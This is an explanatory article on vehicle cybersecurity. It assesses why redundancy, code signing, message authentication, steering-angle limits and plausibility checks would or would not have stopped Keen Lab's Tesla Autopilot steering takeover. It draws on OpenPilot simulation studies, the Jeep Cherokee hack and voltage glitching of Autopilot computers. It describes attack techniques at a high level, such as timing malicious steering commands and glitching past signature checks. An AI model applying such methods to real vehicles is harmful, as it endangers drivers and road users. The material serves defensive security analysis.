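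The researchers inferred this from the wiring and the software, and didn't describe any test such as switching off the second processor. A processor without cameras could still have checked something simple, such as whether the requested steering angle was changing too fast.

Even a fully working second processor might not have helped. The two ran basically the same software, and the lab believed its attacks would be easy as long as that remained true. Duplicate hardware protects against a broken chip because two chips rarely break at once, but a flaw in shared software is present on both from the start.

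### Code signing

Code signing, which Tesla introduced after Keen's 2016 attack, checks software before the car installs or starts it, so it can stop an attacker from permanently replacing a program. But Keen's researchers changed the transmitting program while it was running, after any such check would have finished.

To catch that, the car would have to keep checking its programs as they run. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes techniques that do this. It notes that they often need extra computing power and special hardware, and that researchers haven't evaluated many of them for CAN systems.

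### Message authentication

Message authentication can stop an attacker who controls another unit in the car and sends commands while impersonating the Autopilot computer, because that attacker can't produce a valid message without the secret key.

Message authentication would have done little against Keen's attack, because the altered program was the legitimate sender. Suppose the Autopilot computer had added a code, calculated with a secret key, to each steering command. The researchers could have changed the angle, say from 5 to 30 degrees, before the computer calculated the code, and the false command would have carried a valid code. Keeping the key in a separate secure chip would have prevented them from copying it, but the chip would still have authenticated any command the altered program gave it.

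Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that these schemes work only if each unit keeps its keys secret and nobody can bypass the checks on its software.

Replacing CAN with a newer network wouldn't solve this either. Serag and colleagues traced the known attacks to nine root causes, only two of which are specific to the CAN family: how it handles errors and how its units read individual bits. Most of the others come from sharing one channel among many units, or from the rest of the car.

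The researchers also imagined an ideal network on which only authorised units could send each message and nobody could block or read another unit's traffic. A compromised unit could still send false data in its own messages, because confirming who sent a steering angle doesn't confirm that the angle is right. This is true whatever standard the network uses. The researchers' predictions about particular attacks are tentative, because they reviewed the standards for newer networks instead of attacking real ones.

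### Limits on the angle

A car can also reject steering commands with too large an angle or too sudden a change. This could stop the most violent misuse, such as turning the wheel all the way on a motorway. The angle limit has to depend on speed, since parking requires large angles.

But at high speed even a small angle is dangerous if the car holds it for long enough. Suppose an attacker turns the steering wheel of a car on a straight road by 2 degrees and keeps it there. The car is travelling at 100 km/h, its wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) is 2.96 metres, and its front wheels turn 1 degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel. The 15 is an assumption, and the calculation uses simple geometry:

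- The front wheels turn by 2 ÷ 15, or about 0.13 degrees.
- The car follows a circle with a radius of 2.96 ÷ tan(0.13°), or about 1,270 metres using the unrounded angle.
- In 2.5 seconds it travels about 69.4 metres.
- It moves sideways by about 69.4² ÷ (2 × 1,270), or 1.9 metres.

A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. It would start to cross the line after about 1.6 seconds, and the turn would feel gentle because the sideways acceleration would be only about 0.6 m/s². A real car's tyres and suspension would change these numbers somewhat.

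A limit on the steering angle can't block this 2-degree command without also blocking normal driving, because a bend with a radius of 1,270 metres requires the same angle.

### Judging whether the manoeuvre makes sense

To reject the 2-degree turn, the car would need to compare the command with the road. A separate system could check where the lane goes, how fast the car is moving and what the driver is doing, and refuse a turn that fits none of these.

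Serag and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem because the system needs a model of the whole car and its surroundings. They recommend more research on it, since a false value can be correctly formatted, arrive on time and still be authenticated. A simple checking system might also judge a sudden swerve around a pedestrian to be wrong, and blocking it could cause the accident the check was meant to prevent.

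The system would also need its own source of information. If it relied on lane data from the Autopilot computer, an attacker with root access to that computer could falsify the data along with the steering command.

### Two simulation studies of OpenPilot

OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many existing cars. It is convenient for testing these checks because researchers can read its code and safety limits.

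Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, corrupted OpenPilot's output commands, so their study is the closer match to Keen's takeover. In a driving simulator, a car travelling at 60 mph approached a slower one. The attack software waited for a vulnerable moment, such as when the car was within 10 centimetres of the edge of its lane, and then issued whichever steering, acceleration or braking commands were dangerous at that moment. It kept every command within OpenPilot's limits.

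Of 1,440 attacks, 83.4% caused a hazard, which the researchers defined as following too closely, leaving the lane or stopping for no reason. Accidents followed in 44.5%. Attacks with random timing and duration caused hazards in only 39.8% of runs, so timing mattered a great deal. OpenPilot's forward-collision warning never came on.

The simulated driver prevented almost none of these hazards, partly because it responded to warnings and to commands that exceeded the limits, and the attacks were designed to cause neither. A real driver might notice the car drifting towards a guardrail. In other runs, the researchers used larger commands that the simulated driver could notice. It still prevented no hazards from attacks on the steering alone, because those hazards developed in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average and the driver needed 2.5 seconds to respond.

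The starting conditions also affected the results. Attacks that stayed within the limits caused a hazard in every run when they steered right and in 37.5% of runs when they steered left. The car started nearer to the right guardrail, on a road that curved left. Even without an attack, it crossed lane lines about once every two seconds.

Zhou and colleagues ran OpenPilot without automatic emergency braking or the separate hardware interface that checks commands on their way to the car. Chen, Xiao and colleagues added software versions of both in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). They imitated the effect of perception attacks by feeding OpenPilot a false distance to the car ahead, a false curve in the lane, or both. Without protection, every run ended in an accident.

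| Protection | Accidents prevented: false distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Automatic braking using the false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command check and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The false-distance results are good evidence that a safety check works better with an independent source of information. The same braking system prevented every accident when it used its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the false data.

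Braking also prevented some accidents in the false-curve runs, because the car stopped before leaving the lane. But all the protections together prevented only about half of these accidents.

The command check is harder to assess because the researchers never tested it without the driver. In the false-curve runs, adding it changed the prevention rate from 48.3% to 45.8%, a difference of three runs out of 120. This fits the 2-degree example, since a wrong curve can produce a command well within the limits.

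With both attacks together, the worst result with a driver, 38.3%, came from runs without automatic braking. Chen and colleagues say the combined protections did worse than the driver alone because automatic braking overrode the driver, but that can't explain the drop to 38.3%. The paper doesn't give another cause.

Neither study's percentages apply directly to a Tesla, because both studies took place in simulators and Autopilot has different software and may have different limits. In Chen and colleagues' study, the control software was also intact, whereas an attacker who controls the software can adjust the commands as the driver resists.

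### The driver as the last check

Tesla dismissed the lane attack by saying that a driver can always override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes. Whether that was true during the gamepad attack depends on how hard the driver would have had to pull on the wheel, and Tencent Keen Security Lab reported no measurement of that force.

OpenPilot's designers intended the driver to be able to override it with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque on the steering wheel. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, 3 newton-metres takes a pull of about 16 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.6-kilogram bag, which almost any driver could manage.

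During an attack, it also matters which computer detects that the driver is pulling on the wheel. If the power steering unit detects the pull and reduces its motor's force by itself, an attacker who controls only the Autopilot computer can't prevent it. If the unit waits for the Autopilot computer to stop requesting a steering angle, the attacker can keep sending requests. The lab didn't report which of these applied to its test car.

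The driver also has to react in time. Chen and colleagues repeated their false-curve runs with the driver as the only protection, varying the reaction time. Drivers prevented 77.5% of accidents when they responded in 1 second and 40% when they took 3.5 seconds. Someone with both hands on the wheel would probably feel an unexpected turn quickly, but assistance systems make it easier to stop paying attention.

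### Comparison with the Jeep takeover

Others had steered a car by taking over its computers before Keen did. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe breaking into a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result. They reached the steering through the parking assistant, whose control unit could signal the power steering to turn the wheel.

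At first they ran into the same problem as Keen. When they sent false parking commands alongside the real ones, the Jeep detected the conflict and switched the parking assistant off. The Jeep handled the conflict better than a Toyota Prius they had studied earlier, whose brakes followed whichever message arrived more often.

The researchers solved the problem by putting the genuine parking unit into a diagnostic mode, which silenced it. Most control units enter this mode only below about 5 to 10 mph, so the attack worked only at low speed. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015) said the researchers could control the steering wheel only in reverse.

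Keen's researchers left the genuine sender of steering commands running and changed what it sent. They didn't have to hide conflicting messages or disable another unit, which probably helps explain why their attack also worked at high speed.

The Jeep's low-speed restriction held for about a year. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, reported that the pair had taken control of the same Jeep at high speed. According to Sophos, the power steering was designed to accept parking commands only at very low speed. The researchers got around this by making the car ignore messages from its own units and forcing the parking unit into a mode meant for software updates, in which it sent no messages.

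Rambus reports that a flaw in the steering unit let an attacker lock the wheel against a driver who tried to turn it. Driver override can therefore fail if an attacker reaches the steering unit itself, which Keen didn't report doing.

In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) stressed code signing. In both the Jeep attack and Keen's 2016 Tesla attack, the attackers reprogrammed a gateway that didn't verify new software. Miller doubted that the Jeep project would have continued past the entertainment unit if the Jeep's gateway had verified new software. The article describes steering "at speed" as part of the 2015 work, but the 2015 paper supports steering only at low speeds.

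Miller's other main lesson, which fits Keen's later takeover better, was that any car can be broken into, so cars should also detect attacks and respond, for example by switching off the features that are easiest to misuse. The researchers had successfully attacked the Jeep hundreds of times, and it never reported a problem to Chrysler. But a detector that watched only message traffic might have missed Keen's attack, because the altered commands came from the usual program.

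### Later research on Tesla's hardware

Later research on the Autopilot computer has concentrated on gaining access to it. A team at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to cause an error at a chosen moment. An error during a signature check may cause the chip to accept software that it should reject.

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used voltage glitching to bypass all the startup security of an Nvidia chip found in Autopilot. Tesla had already switched to chips of its own design in 2019, but voltage glitching worked on those too. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes a December 2023 talk by researchers from the same university who broke into version 3 of the Autopilot hardware. They gained root access, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts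 Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues then repeated the attack on version 4, which dates from 2023. They found no new protection against it, although they had to remove more components from the board. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or roughly one every six seconds at about 33 attempts per second.

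These attacks require someone to open the computer and modify its circuit board, so they don't give a stranger control of a passing car. Breier and Hou argue that physical attacks still deserve attention, because an attacker can buy a spare unit and study it without a time limit. The attacker may then be able to use what they learn, such as a secret key that many cars share, against other vehicles. Yet two of the three example methods in the industry's cybersecurity standard give every attack that needs physical access the lowest feasibility rating, however weak the device's security is.

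The work on version 4 also shows that its main chip contains separate processors for safety and security. The slides describe the safety processor's part in starting the computer and handling encryption keys, but don't mention it checking steering commands.

Tessie's fault list for newer Teslas includes a separate monitoring message, which is a better clue to how the steering checks may have changed. But a correct counter in that message shows only that messages are arriving in order, so this check couldn't reject a 2-degree turn on a straight road.
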